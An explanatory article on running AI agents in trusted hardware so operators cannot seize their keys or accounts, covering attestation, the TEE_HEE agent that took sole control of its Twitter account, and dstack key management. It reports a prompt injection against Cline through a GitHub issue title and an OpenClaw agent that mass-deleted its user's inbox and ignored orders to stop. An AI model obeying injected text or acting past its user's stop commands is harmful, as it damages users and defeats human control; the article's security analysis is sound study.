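# AI agents that neither their operators nor outsiders can seize: trusted execution and self-custody

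## How an agent can be seized, and what protected hardware promises

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending a payment, publishing a post or running a command, and ordinary software carries them out. Some agents have their own money, usually cryptocurrency, and accounts on services such as Twitter. Since late 2024, developers, mostly from the cryptocurrency industry, have run such agents inside protected areas of a processor, which are meant to hide the agent's keys and passwords from everyone, including the people who deployed it. They call these agents sovereign or "unruggable", a word that comes from token fraud.

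### An ordinary agent on a rented server

Most agents have no such protection. A developer (the operator) rents a server from a hosting company (the host) and starts the agent there. The server's disk holds the agent's standing instructions (its prompt), the passwords to its outside accounts and the private key to its wallet. The key is a very large random number, and the wallet is software that stores it and uses it to sign transactions. The coins are entries on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. Those computers accept any transaction with a correct signature, no matter who signed it. Anyone who copies the key can therefore spend the coins, and no bank can reverse the payment.

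The operator can empty the agent's account or rewrite its prompt. *The Future of Crypto x AI*, a blog post from Oasis, a blockchain project that promotes confidential computing, says a developer who holds an agent's private key can "take any financial decision they like". The host has much the same power, because the hypervisor, the software that runs rented virtual machines, can ordinarily read and write all of their memory.

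A stranger who gets into the operator's server or logins can also seize the agent. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on users of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant released in November 2025, who had left its administrative web page open to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, found hundreds of such servers in a cursory search. A visitor could read the complete configuration file, including every credential the agent used, and could then impersonate the operator and filter what the operator saw. If an operator loses interest and abandons the server, it may keep running for months with its old passwords, and anyone who breaks in later also gets the agent's wallet and accounts.

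*Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, considers how to keep an agent's assets safe even if someone compromises the machine it runs on. That machine is often remote, because a capable agent often needs more computing power than a laptop has. One option is to put the agent and its key inside protected hardware. Another is to split the key among several servers that each run a copy of the agent. The servers first agree on a transaction and then sign it jointly, without any of them ever holding the whole key. A reply to the post proposed replacing the private key with a smart contract, a program that a blockchain's computers store and run. A smart contract can hold funds and release them only under coded conditions, such as a mathematical proof that the approved agent produced the transaction. Such proofs still take a great deal of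 computation for large models. Much of the appeal of protected hardware is that it needs neither duplicate servers nor proofs.

### Four routes of capture

Capturing an agent means gaining control of its keys, code, accounts or decisions. An attacker, who may well be the operator, can do this in four ways.

The most direct way to seize an agent is to copy its keys from disk, memory or a backup. The agent keeps running undisturbed, but the attacker can now sign in its name.

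An attacker can seize an agent without ever seeing a key. Anyone who can install a new version of the agent, or edit its prompt, can make it sign a transfer, so every update mechanism is a potential route of attack.

An attacker can steer an agent's decisions without taking its keys or changing its code. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page, an email or a post that the agent will read. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In a memory injection, the attacker plants false records in the agent's stored memory to influence a later action. Krebs on Security described a prompt injection against Cline, an AI coding assistant. According to the security firm Grith, on 28 January 2026 an attacker opened an issue on Cline's GitHub page whose title contained a hidden instruction to install a package. Cline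 used an AI session to sort incoming issues, and the session read the title. After several further exploits, the attacker's package went out in an official update, and thousands of computers received a copy of OpenClaw that their owners had not asked for.

The last way to seize an agent is through its outside accounts and their recovery procedures. Twitter treats whoever can pass its login and password-reset checks as the account's owner. An operator who still controls the recovery email address can therefore take the account back without access to the server. Domain names, cloud accounts and written backups of a wallet key carry the same risk.

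Shutting an agent down means stopping it from running or acting, which is separate from seizing it and requires none of these four routes. A host can cut the power without gaining control of the agent's wallet, and a thief with a copied key can drain the wallet while the agent keeps running. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of her OpenClaw agent's decisions when it began mass-deleting her inbox and her typed orders to stop had no effect. She still had the computer hosting the agent, and had to run to it to intervene.

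Ritual, a company building a blockchain for autonomous agents, also distinguishes the two. In Ritual's *TEEs as the Execution Layer of Autonomous Intelligence*, the test of an agent's "emancipation" is whether another actor can "seize the permissions that make the output actionable". The company lists surviving the loss of any one machine as a separate property, "immortality", and concedes that protected hardware alone cannot provide it.

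### What an enclave does

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a processor feature that isolates a program and its memory from the machine's owner and operating system. Intel's older version, SGX, protects a single process. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, so a developer can move an existing agent into one with little rewriting.

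According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023), the processor generates a random encryption key for each confidential virtual machine, and that key never leaves the encryption hardware. The processor encrypts data before sending them to main memory, so they are readable only inside the processor package. A hypervisor that tries to read the protected memory gets zeros. If it writes there, the processor detects the change at the next read and marks the data as poisoned, and the virtual machine stops permanently. Tampering of this kind therefore only lets the host stop the agent, which it could already do by switching the machine off.

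### One start-up, step by step

An outsider cannot tell from encryption alone whether the hidden program is the one its developer promised, so the processor also provides measurement and remote attestation. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration. In TDX it is 48 bytes long, and changing a single bit of the input produces a completely different hash. In remote attestation, the machine sends signed measurements to a remote party.

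Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Dstack*, describe how a TDX virtual machine boots under dstack, the open-source system they develop at Phala Network. Each component hashes the next before handing over control, and the result goes into a hardware register.

| Register | What the hash covers | What computes the hash |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Virtual firmware | Intel's TDX module |
| RTMR0 | Configuration of processors, memory and devices | The firmware |
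| RTMR1 | Linux kernel | The firmware |
| RTMR2 | Read-only root file system | A small temporary system that the kernel loads |
| RTMR3 | The application and its key management system | Software in the root file system |

The hypervisor finalizes MRTD when it builds the virtual machine. The other four registers start at zero, and software can extend them but cannot overwrite them. To extend a register, the processor joins the new value to the old content and hashes the two together:

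`RTMR_new = SHA384(RTMR_old || value)`

The register's final value thus depends on every entry and their order. A malicious program that starts late can add an entry, but it cannot feasibly restore the value that an untampered start would have left.

A stranger who wants to check the agent sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report. The virtual machine requests a report that contains the register values and this number, and the processor authenticates the report with a key that only the processor holds. Outsiders cannot check this authentication, so a small enclave written by Intel, the Quoting Enclave, verifies the report on the same machine and signs it with its attestation key. The signed report is called a quote. Intel has issued a certificate for another key on the platform, and that key certifies the attestation key, so the stranger can trace the signatures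 back to Intel. The stranger must still confirm that the random number matches, that Intel has revoked none of the keys, that the platform's firmware is up to date, and that the registers contain the expected values.

The expected values come from published code. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* works through an example for TEE_HEE, an agent that began posting on Twitter in October 2024. In the version of dstack that ran it, RTMR3 recorded three entries: a hash of the root file system, a hash of the configuration file that names the agent's program, and a hash of a certificate. A short script in the article starts from zero, feeds in the three hashes in order, and produces the RTMR3 value in the agent's quote. The configuration file identifies the program by hash, so a reader can trace the processor's signature to a program image that anyone can download.

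The stranger still needs evidence that a certain wallet belongs to the measured program. The field that carries the random number has room for 64 bytes, and the virtual machine can put the hash of a public key it has just generated there. Cheng and colleagues describe this method for secure web connections, and it works equally well for an agent's signing key. Whether the private key stays inside the virtual machine depends on the code, and a program that wrote its private key to a public log would produce an equally valid quote.

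### Keys that survive a restart

Keys that exist only in an enclave's memory disappear when the machine restarts or fails, as Phala notes in a post on backing up agents' keys. An agent with a wallet therefore has to store its key on disk in a form that nobody else can open. Engineers do this by sealing, in which the enclave encrypts the secret under a key that the processor will derive again only for approved code. If the developer ties the seal to an exact measurement, a replacement program cannot open it, which closes the second route of capture. This also prevents repairs, because a corrected version has a new measurement and cannot open the seal either.

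Conventional sealing also ties the data to one chip. It derives the encryption key from a secret unique to that chip, so another machine cannot decrypt the data even with identical code, as Zhou and colleagues point out. If the chip breaks and no other copy of the key to the money exists, nobody can access the money. Dstack moves the keys to a service outside the processor, so they survive a broken chip, but somebody must decide which code may receive them.

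### What a valid quote leaves open

A valid quote proves that this code started on hardware of this kind, but not that the code is safe. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on AMD's technology, call a measurement "identity, not behavior". The processor will report the hash of a backdoored system as accurately as any other. The measurement also does not detect steering attacks, because it stays the same when an agent falls for an injected prompt.

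A quote identifies only the finished program, so a developer could publish clean source code and run something else. Outsiders can rule this out if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the source gets the same file bit for bit. Phala admitted that TEE_HEE's base system did not yet fully meet that standard. Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* that customers of commercial clouds often get evidence about the platform and the launch but little or no evidence about the code that runs.

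A quote also cannot show that whoever holds the machine is honest. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that TDX and SEV-SNP reports certify that a chip is genuine but not where it is. Location matters because Intel and AMD do not promise to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Users therefore depend on a trustworthy data centre to keep attackers away from the hardware, yet the quote does not identify the data centre, as Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) explain in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at Ritual points out that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and that a person who boots it on a TDX machine in a basement gets a quote that looks exactly like one from Google. Researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical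 access and about $1,000 of equipment can extract signing keys and forge quotes. Phala had told TEE_HEE's followers that even hackers with physical access to the hardware could not tamper with the agent, a stronger promise than either chipmaker gives.

The proposed remedy is a custody endorsement, a signed or witnessed statement of who physically controls a given processor. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that cloud companies publish their chips' identifiers so that users can check the identifier in a quote against the list. *Proof of Cloud* pairs the quote with a second signed report from a security module that the cloud provider vouches for. Both approaches would reassure only users who trust the cloud company.

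A quote also does not oblige the host to keep the agent running. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential computing at public clouds, leaves availability out of its analysis because the provider can by design stop an enclave at any moment. Asad and colleagues likewise say that on AMD the host can terminate the virtual machine, starve it of resources or refuse to start it, and that no design can prevent this when the adversary "controls the power switch". The host may also be able to restart the agent from an old copy of its encrypted disk. The agent would then run without its most recent records, possibly including those of payments it had already made. Zhou and colleagues recommend a counter that exposes stale data, but they leave each application's developer to add one.

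### The word "unruggable"

The term "rug pull" comes from the idiom of pulling the rug out from under someone. *From Viral to Void* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) defines it in cryptocurrency as a scheme in which a team attracts investors' money to a project and then suddenly withdraws it, leaving the investors with worthless tokens. In one American case, the creators of an NFT collection called Frosties allegedly abandoned the project within hours of selling out in January 2022, according to the IRS's *Two defendants charged In non-fungible token (NFT) fraud and money laundering scheme*.

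The most common form exploits how new tokens trade. The developers fill a pool with their token and an established currency such as ether, and a smart contract sets prices so that each trade keeps the product of the two quantities constant (x × y = k). If the pool holds 100 ether and 1,000,000 tokens and charges no fees, an investor who sells 10,000 tokens receives about 0.99 ether. If the developers first withdraw 99.9% of the pool, 0.1 ether and 1,000 tokens remain. The same sale then brings in about 0.09 ether, and the next seller gets almost nothing. Song and colleagues also describe teams that mint unlimited new tokens for themselves, block investors from selling, or swap a contract's code for a malicious version.

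Honest projects responded by giving up the power to withdraw from the pool. They locked their claim on it in a time-locked contract or sent it to an address that nobody controls, as *CRPWarner* (2024) explains. "Unruggable" became a selling point for tokens with such locks. Alchemy's *Unruggable Meme* describes a toolkit of that name, which launches tokens with permanently locked liquidity and a cap on the team's share. But the lock prevents only one kind of cheating. Fire Doji's *Liquidity on PumpSwap* warns users of that exchange that a developer who cannot drain the locked pool can still crash the price by selling a large holding of tokens.

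Enclave companies then applied the word to agents. Phala wrote that the owner of an ordinary server can "rug" an agent by accessing its passwords and keys, and that an enclave makes the agent unruggable. Phala's *aICO* went further and proposed that agents in enclaves should raise and manage investors' money in place of human founders. As with tokens, how much the label means depends on the specific protections behind it. An operator who cannot read the wallet key may still control the recovery email address or have the right to approve the next version of the code.

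## TEE_HEE: an agent that locked its makers out of its accounts

On 29 October 2024, an AI agent called TEE_HEE began posting on X (formerly Twitter) from an account its builders could not log in to. The builders came from Nous Research, a company that develops open language models, and Teleport, a project of the Ethereum infrastructure company Flashbots. Nous Research's announcement, *setting your pet rock free*, names six creators by their online handles. One of them, socrates1024, is the computer scientist Andrew Miller. The Sina Habibian Podcast introduces him as working on product at Teleport.

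TEE_HEE posted every 30 minutes and had an Ethereum wallet. It ran in a confidential virtual machine under dstack. Oasis's post *The Agentic Web*, which also promoted Oasis's enclave product, called TEE_HEE the first provably autonomous agent in an enclave.

### The hidden human

The best-known AI personality on Twitter that autumn was Truth Terminal, whose admirers had driven up the price of a token called GOAT. According to Nous Research, a person copied the model's output and pasted it into Twitter. Followers could not tell whether that person relayed it faithfully. TEE_HEE's makers called this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside.

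People had reason to be suspicious. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 case in which developers impersonated their own agent for financial gain, and allegations that others manipulated an agent's output to advertise tokens.

TEE_HEE's makers wanted an account whose current password no human had ever seen, and evidence of this that a stranger could check. A developer's promise to stay out of the account would not be enough, because nobody can prove that they have forgotten a password.

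### Taking over an account that already existed

The wallet was easier to secure than the agent's other accounts because the program generated the private key inside the enclave, and its code never passed the key to an outside service. The key had no previous owner, and Ethereum has no central authority that can issue a replacement.

A person has to open a Twitter account, and that person knows the password and has linked an email address and perhaps a phone number. Teleport had already dealt with a milder version of this problem. *TEE-enabled Social Games* describes an experiment, Bobu's Magic Show, in which Twitter users let an enclave post from their accounts. The enclave held only a permission token, and a smart contract counted its uses so that nobody could use the same permission twice. Users kept their passwords and could withdraw consent at any time on Twitter's settings page. This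 arrangement would not have worked for TEE_HEE, because makers who kept the password could have cancelled the token or posted in the agent's name.

So the enclave took over the whole account. The program inside it ran a web browser without a screen and worked through the same pages that a person would use to change a password:

1. The makers gave the program the address and password of a mailbox at Cock.li, an email provider. The program checked that the mailbox had no recovery options, generated a new password and set it. The mailbox had to come first because Twitter lets whoever controls an account's email address reset its password.
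2. The program logged in to Twitter with the password the makers had supplied and replaced it with a new one. It changed the account's email address to the mailbox it now controlled. It then deleted any phone number, disconnected all linked apps and ended all open sessions. A linked app with an old token can go on posting after a password change, and a browser that is still logged in does not need the password at all.
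3. The program requested an OAuth token, a credential that lets software use an account without its password, and approved the request through its own browser. The token allowed it to read, post and handle direct messages. The makers preferred this to having the program click through web pages indefinitely, because the interface was cleaner and less likely to set off Twitter's anomaly detection.

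TEE_HEE's makers considered running a mail server inside the enclave but chose Cock.li because it allowed mailboxes without a recovery address and its password page was easy to automate.

### What the quote established

Immediately after the password reset, the program requested a quote from the processor and put the name of the Twitter account in the field for the program's own data. Nous Research argued that a quote with this name could exist only once the agent had sole control of the account.

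That argument depends on the code, because the processor would have signed the account name even if the program had not changed any password. A sceptic therefore had to read the source to confirm that it requested the quote only after the reset, and then confirm that the processor had run that same code.

This was difficult on the first day. According to Phala's timeline, the agent appeared at 3:16 p.m. Pacific time, and its makers announced it at 4:11 but did not publish the code until 7:19. The announcement still has "TODO" in three places where links to the quote, the program image and the virtual machine image belong, but it ends with a working link to the attestation.

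The hash of the configuration file linked the quote to the public program, but the makers could not publish the file because they had also used it to pass API keys to the agent. Phala worked around this with a zero-knowledge proof, which proves cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof showed that the secret file had the measured hash and that one particular line in it named the public image. The check Phala published tests only the hash and that line. According to Phala, such files also set startup arguments and environment variables. Either can change how a program behaves, so outsiders had to trust the makers about them. Phala expected later versions of dstack to handle secrets separately, so that a plain hash comparison would be enough.

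Another oddity in Phala's decoded copy of the quote is that two of its four runtime registers, RTMR1 and RTMR2, contain only zeros. The registers start at zero, so nothing had recorded an entry in either, and any evidence about the operating system's kernel had to come from the remaining measurements.

Phala also claimed more than the attestation could prove. At 4:45 that afternoon, 34 minutes after the announcement, a stranger created a token called $TEE, and its notional value reached $45 million. Phala assured buyers that the attestation data made it easy to verify that the agent had no connection to the token. Attestation can support the claim that the agent's program did not issue the token, but it cannot show who created or owned it, because people can issue and buy tokens from wallets unconnected to the enclave. The makers said the experiment was not affiliated with any token.

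### What stayed outside the enclave

The enclave held the agent's accounts, its database of stored text and the loop that controlled when it acted. The language model ran outside the enclave. For each post, the program sent a request to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models hosted by many companies, and used whatever response it got. The makers acknowledged that they were trusting OpenRouter to run the queries faithfully.

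This is a large exception for a project about hidden humans. Someone at OpenRouter, or at the company hosting the model, could have typed the replies, and TEE_HEE would have posted them with its quote unchanged. A secure connection can show that an answer came from OpenRouter, but not what produced it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe the same limit in oracles, the components that fetch web data for blockchain programs. An oracle can guarantee which website a weather report came from, but not that the report is correct.

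Grigor and colleagues make the point formally. They treat an agent as a core, meaning the language model, together with a set of tools, and suppose that each part comes with its own method of proving that it worked correctly. They then prove that the combined proof is sound, but only against attackers whom every one of the separate proofs can withstand:

`Adv_agent = Adv_core ∩ Adv_tool1 ∩ Adv_tool2 ∩ …`

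Here each `Adv` is the class of attackers that a proof can withstand, and ∩ gives the attackers common to all the classes. TEE_HEE had no proof for its core, so its guarantee holds only if OpenRouter and the model's host are honest.

Developers have few good ways to avoid trusting the model provider. Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that uses "web proofs", in which an independent notary takes part in the encrypted connection to the provider without seeing the text, then signs a record of the exchange. In their tests, the first message took roughly 15 to 80 per cent longer than an unproven call, and the 32nd took about two to eight times as long. The notary certifies only that the provider sent the answer, so Grigor and colleagues still assume, as TEE_HEE's makers did, that the provider behaves. Mathematical proofs of the model's computation would remove that assumption, but Grigor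 and colleagues cite about 15 seconds of work for a network with only 61,000 parameters, and language models have billions. It is more practical to run an openly available model inside an enclave, on graphics processors that support one.

Twitter and Cock.li were also outside the enclave. Twitter keeps the account on its own servers and could suspend it, or reset the password and give the account to somebody else. Cock.li could close the mailbox. Its administrators could presumably also get into the mailbox and request a Twitter password reset, which would be the fourth route to capture, through an account's recovery procedure. Running a mail server inside the enclave would have removed the reliance on Cock.li but not on Twitter.

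Nous Research suggested two ways to address the dependence on Twitter. Platforms could run their own login systems inside enclaves that outsiders can check. Alternatively, an agent could sign each message with its wallet key, and readers could disregard any message without a valid signature. Twitter could still delete posts, but neither its staff nor the agent's makers could forge a signed one. The makers offered signing as an easier way to build a provably autonomous agent, whereas TEE_HEE's claim to autonomy rested on exclusive control of its account.

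Finally, the whole agent ran on one machine. The virtual machine had no administrator login or remote access, so an administrator could only stop it. The makers openly acknowledged that they could "simply pull the power plug". Nous Research and Teleport's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, the project's GitHub page, lists this single point of failure among the current limitations, alongside the reliance on OpenRouter.

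They also claimed that only protected hardware can give an agent exclusive ownership, and that splitting a secret among several machines (multi-party computation) cannot. This claim is too strong for a wallet, because servers that each hold part of the key can sign jointly, and the group can survive losing a member. But the servers' owners might collude, a risk the enclave was supposed to avoid.

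### Seven days

TEE_HEE's makers locked themselves out of its accounts for only one week. Seven days after launch, the program was to print the account credentials to its debug log, where the human administrator could read them. The GitHub page where its makers, Nous Research and Teleport, describe this release also lists their three requirements for true autonomy. TEE_HEE did not meet the requirement that the transfer of control "must be technically irreversible", because the release would give the administrator access again.

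The makers described the release of the passwords under the heading "Safety and Upgradeability". If the agent misbehaved, a person could eventually take the account back or move it to a new AI owner. The release also gave the makers a crude way to repair the agent, since they could then install a better version and repeat the handover.

The release was a weak safety measure during the first week, when the only emergency control was shutting down the machine. The program had to be running to print the password, so if the credentials existed only in the machine's memory, shutting it down before the release would have left nobody able to log in again. The makers did not explain whether the credentials would survive a restart or how the program measured seven days. If it relied on a clock that the host could adjust, whoever ran the machine could have triggered the release early.

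The release covered the email and Twitter accounts. The makers said the wallet key never left the enclave and mentioned no exception, so after the seventh day people could have posted as TEE_HEE, but only the agent could have spent its ether.

The deadline also limits what the published quote can prove. A quote records a single moment, and this one contained an account name where a checker's fresh random number would normally go. Someone who examined it a month later would have found the same valid signature and account name, even though the makers might have had the password for weeks by then. They could have learned about the deadline only from the source code or the announcement.

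### "A sophisticated puppet"

Without an attestation of exclusive ownership, followers cannot distinguish an independent agent from a puppet. TEE_HEE's makers went further and concluded that an AI without one is "not an agent, it's just a sophisticated puppet". But the missing attestation doesn't show that someone controls the AI. The makers themselves allowed that Truth Terminal's operators might be relaying its output faithfully, in which case Truth Terminal was choosing its own words but could not prove it.

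It is also doubtful that attestation lets them make that distinction. People wrote TEE_HEE's program, chose its model and decided that it should post every half hour. Attestation could show that nobody changed the program after it started, but the makers could still have scripted its behaviour in advance. The model was also unproven, and anyone who controlled the replies from OpenRouter controlled what the agent wrote.

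Grigor and colleagues distinguish between authenticating an agent's output, which means proving that it came from the declared program and model, and what they call host-independent autonomy. Host-independent autonomy also requires that the host cannot significantly influence the agent's decisions by covert means, such as by delaying or suppressing messages. They claim only authentication for their own system, and describe the "Pet Rock" prototype, their name for TEE_HEE's design, as "limited in scope". TEE_HEE's host could not read the agent's encrypted traffic, but it could choose when to cut the connection and so control when the agent could communicate.

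If the hardware was secure, the published code matched the running program and the undisclosed settings were harmless, then for a week nobody at Nous Research or Teleport could log in to the account, post from it or delete its posts. Truth Terminal's followers had no comparable assurance. The makers presented this guarantee as an answer to who was doing the thinking, but it covered only who could use the account.

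### After the deadline

The seven days ended on 5 November 2024. Neither Nous Research nor Teleport appears to have published an account of whether the program printed the credentials or what anyone did with them. Nous Research's list of releases has an entry for the agent, dated 29 October 2024, under the category "simulator".

*TEE.CEO*, a later but undated post on the Flashbots forum, describes a comic "AI CEO" with a public and a private personality. According to the post, the public one runs in Intel TDX "alongside tee_hee_he", TEE_HEE's Twitter handle, which suggests that TEE_HEE was still running when the post appeared. The private one reportedly runs on a graphics processor with its own enclave. If that description is accurate, at least part of the new agent's model runs inside protected hardware, whereas TEE_HEE relied on OpenRouter.

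Miller has since co-written the 25-author survey by Allen and colleagues, whose August 2026 version lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with decentralised systems and cryptocurrency. They call for research into which of these threats are realistic and which countermeasures would work. TEE_HEE was far from unstoppable, since it could be unplugged and had a seven-day limit. Its makers chose the time limit deliberately, but its dependence on a single machine was a shortcoming that other developers soon set out to remove.

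## dstack: keys that outlive the machine and the people who can release them

Phala, which first built dstack, tries to keep an agent from depending on a single machine by using a key management service, a separate program that can give the agent the same keys on another machine. But whoever decides which code may receive those keys can also take the agent's money.

### A key that dies with its processor

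Only the chip that sealed a wallet key can recover it, so if the host withdraws the machine, nobody can reach the agent's money. This can happen without ill will, when a hosting company goes bankrupt, replaces old servers or ends a contract. A dishonest host could also switch the machine off and demand a ransom for coins it cannot steal.

Zhou and colleagues also object to chip-bound keys because nobody can change the secret built into a chip. Once an attacker extracts it, the chip stays vulnerable even after the manufacturer repairs the flaw that exposed it.

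Dstack still offers chip-bound keys. Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery* recommends them for testing and for applications that need only one machine, and the key service for production.

### How the key service works

The key service runs in enclaves of its own, on machines called nodes. It holds a large random number, the root key, and computes every application's keys from it with a key derivation function (KDF), which works much like a hash:

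`application key = KDF(root key, application identifier, purpose)`

The same inputs always produce the same key, so the service does not need to store any agent's keys. Someone who learns one application's key cannot use it to work out the root key or another application's keys. According to Zhou and colleagues, each application gets a signing key that an Ethereum wallet can use, a key for its web certificates, and a key that protects the passwords and settings its developer sends it. It also gets a disk key, which differs for each running copy of the application.

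The choice of identifier determines whether the keys change when a developer updates the code. *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, Zhou and Yin's early draft of the design, included the hash of the application's code in the formula. Every update would then have changed the keys, and an agent with a derived wallet key would have had to move its money to a new address each time. *Audit of dstack* (2025), a report to Phala by the security firm zkSecurity, says that the identifier is by default a shortened hash of the application's first configuration file. Later updates don't change it, so a new version of an agent inherits the old version's keys.

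Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS* sets out what happens when an agent starts:

1. The virtual machine boots and obtains a quote. The quote covers the compose hash, which is the hash of the configuration file that names the agent's program, and it identifies the machine.
2. The key service checks the quote against Intel's certificates.
3. The service looks up the agent's governance contract on the blockchain. The contract lists the compose hashes and the machines that the agent's owner has approved.
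4. If the compose hash and the machine are both on their lists, the service derives the keys and sends them through an encrypted channel.

To migrate an agent, its operator copies the encrypted disk to a new machine and starts the same software there. The new machine goes through the same checks and receives the same keys.

However, the list of machines can defeat this purpose. When a developer first deploys an agent, Phala's tools approve only the machine it starts on. The key service refuses any other machine until the contract's owner approves it or turns off the machine check. If the owner can no longer sign, an agent with the default settings depends on one machine, just as TEE_HEE did.

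The key service also weakens self-custody. TEE_HEE's enclave generated its own wallet key, which no other program could compute. In dstack, the key service can recompute any agent's derived signing key at any time, and so can anyone who obtains the root key.

The service also must have accurate data from the governance contract, which it gets from companies that answer queries about the blockchain (RPC providers). Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* warns that a malicious provider could report unapproved code as approved, and advises operators to query several independent providers.

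Key rotation limits the damage if an attacker gets some keys. Zhou and Yin add the current period's number to the derivation formula, so each period has its own key. An honest machine deletes old keys, and the service stops sending new ones to a machine reported as compromised, so that machine cannot read data from later periods. If the root key may have leaked, Zhou and colleagues propose a handover during which the old and new root keys both work. Applications re-encrypt their data under the new keys, and the service then destroys the old root key.

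Rotation works better for disks than for wallets. An Ethereum address is derived from its key, so a new root key gives the agent a new address. The agent then has to send its money there before a thief with the old key can spend it, which takes only one transaction.

### Full copies or shares

Zhou and colleagues designed the key service to run on several nodes so that it would not depend on a single machine. In the simplest arrangement, every node has a full copy of the root key. The first node generates the key and sends it to the others after checking their quotes, though a forged quote could defeat this check. Any surviving node can serve all the agents, but an attacker who breaks into any one node gets the keys of every application.

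The alternative is threshold sharing, for which Zhou and colleagues use a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To split a secret among five nodes so that any three can recover it, one chooses a random quadratic curve whose value at x = 0 is the secret, and gives each node one point on the curve. Suppose the secret is 7 and the curve is 7 + 2x + x². The nodes receive its values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Three points determine a quadratic, and the first three nodes can recover the secret with a fixed formula:

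`3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7`

A quadratic can pass through any two points and any possible secret, so two nodes' shares together reveal nothing about the secret. (Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, which makes this exactly true.) With multi-party computation, the nodes can derive applications' keys from their shares without reassembling the root key. They can also periodically replace their shares with points on a new curve through the same secret, so that an attacker cannot combine a share stolen last month with one stolen today.

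The two arrangements protect against different dangers. Suppose an attacker compromises each of five nodes with probability 0.05, each node is offline with probability 0.1, and these events are independent across nodes.

| | Full copy on every node | Any three of five shares |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker obtains the root key | 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23 | ≈ 0.001 |
| Service cannot supply keys | 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 | ≈ 0.009 |

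With shares, a leak requires at least three compromised nodes, so its probability is the sum for three, four and five:

`10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.001`

The same sum with 0.1 and 0.9 gives the probability that at least three nodes are offline. Sharing makes a leak about 200 times less likely and an outage about 850 times more likely. This is usually a good trade for an agent with money. A running agent already has its keys, so a short outage only delays a restart or a move, whereas nobody can take back a leaked key. But if three of the five nodes lose their shares permanently, nobody can recover the root key.

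These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence, which is doubtful here. All the nodes run the same program, perhaps on the same kind of processor, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one can use it against the rest. If one company runs all the nodes, a dishonest administrator may be able to reach them all. A 1 per cent chance of a flaw that exposes all five nodes at once raises the probability of a leak with shares from about 0.001 to about 0.011, and most of that risk comes from the common flaw. Similarly, a 1 per cent chance that all five nodes go down together raises the failure probability for full copies from 0.00001 to about 0.01. Operators can reduce both risks by spreading the nodes over different companies and types of chip, but adding more nodes of the same kind does little.

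Zhou and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that they had developed both arrangements, but Phala's other publications indicate that only full copies are in use. As of May 2026, Phala described the root key as "currently a single point of trust" within the key service's enclave and listed multi-party computation as a future plan. *TEE-Bound VRF with Hardware-Agnostic Key Management*, a Phala post about generating random numbers, likewise describes copies on several nodes and lists a threshold scheme as planned. An attacker therefore probably needs to break into only one node to get the keys of agents on this service.

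### An upgrade, step by step

Two kinds of contract govern the release of keys. Phala operates a shared contract called KmsAuth, with one copy on Ethereum and another on Base, a cheaper blockchain built on Ethereum. KmsAuth records which key service nodes are genuine and which versions of dstack's operating system may run. Each application also has its own contract, DstackApp, whose owner controls the lists of approved compose hashes and machines.

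Suppose a developer wants to fix a bug in an agent. Phala's *Multisig and Governance* describes the procedure:

1. The developer writes a configuration file that names the new program, and Phala's software computes its compose hash. The agent keeps running the old version.
2. The owner of the DstackApp contract signs a transaction that adds the new hash to the approved list. The owner may be a multisig, a contract that acts only when enough of its named members have signed.
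3. Someone tells Phala's cloud service that the transaction has gone through. The cloud service checks the list on the blockchain and restarts the agent with the new version.
4. The new version presents a quote with the new hash. The key service finds the hash on the list and sends the same keys that the old version had.

Phala cannot get a new version accepted by itself at this level, because the key service would not find that version's hash in the contract. The owner can approve any program, because the contract stores only a hash and neither it nor the key service checks what the code does. If the owner approves a version with an extra line that sends them the wallet key, the key service still gives that version the key. Anyone who can approve new code can therefore obtain the keys without breaking into an enclave.

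An owner can steal the agent's signing key while the original agent keeps running with its code unchanged. The key depends on the application's identifier and is the same for every copy, so the owner can approve a malicious version and a second machine, start that version there, and collect the key.

Zhou and Yin anticipated an attack of this kind, which they call the "stealthy deployer attack". A developer deploys a legitimate application and wins users' trust, then installs a version that copies out their data, then restores the legitimate version to remove the evidence. They argue that requiring more signatures would not solve this, because outsiders would still not see the upgrade. Their remedy is to require every change in who may receive keys to begin on the blockchain, where anyone can see it. But observers can judge the new code only if the developer also publishes its source and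 the build is reproducible.

People also see a change too late if it takes effect at once. A timelock, a contract that makes approved changes wait for a fixed period, gives them time to inspect the new code and perhaps withdraw their money. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* recommends a wait of 24 to 72 hours for production systems, together with a multisig of five to seven signers. Both are optional. By default, the owner is the single wallet that deployed the agent, and its decisions take effect immediately. Nobody can skip a timelock in an emergency, however, so if a version turns out to have a security hole, the key service continues to give it keys until the wait is over.

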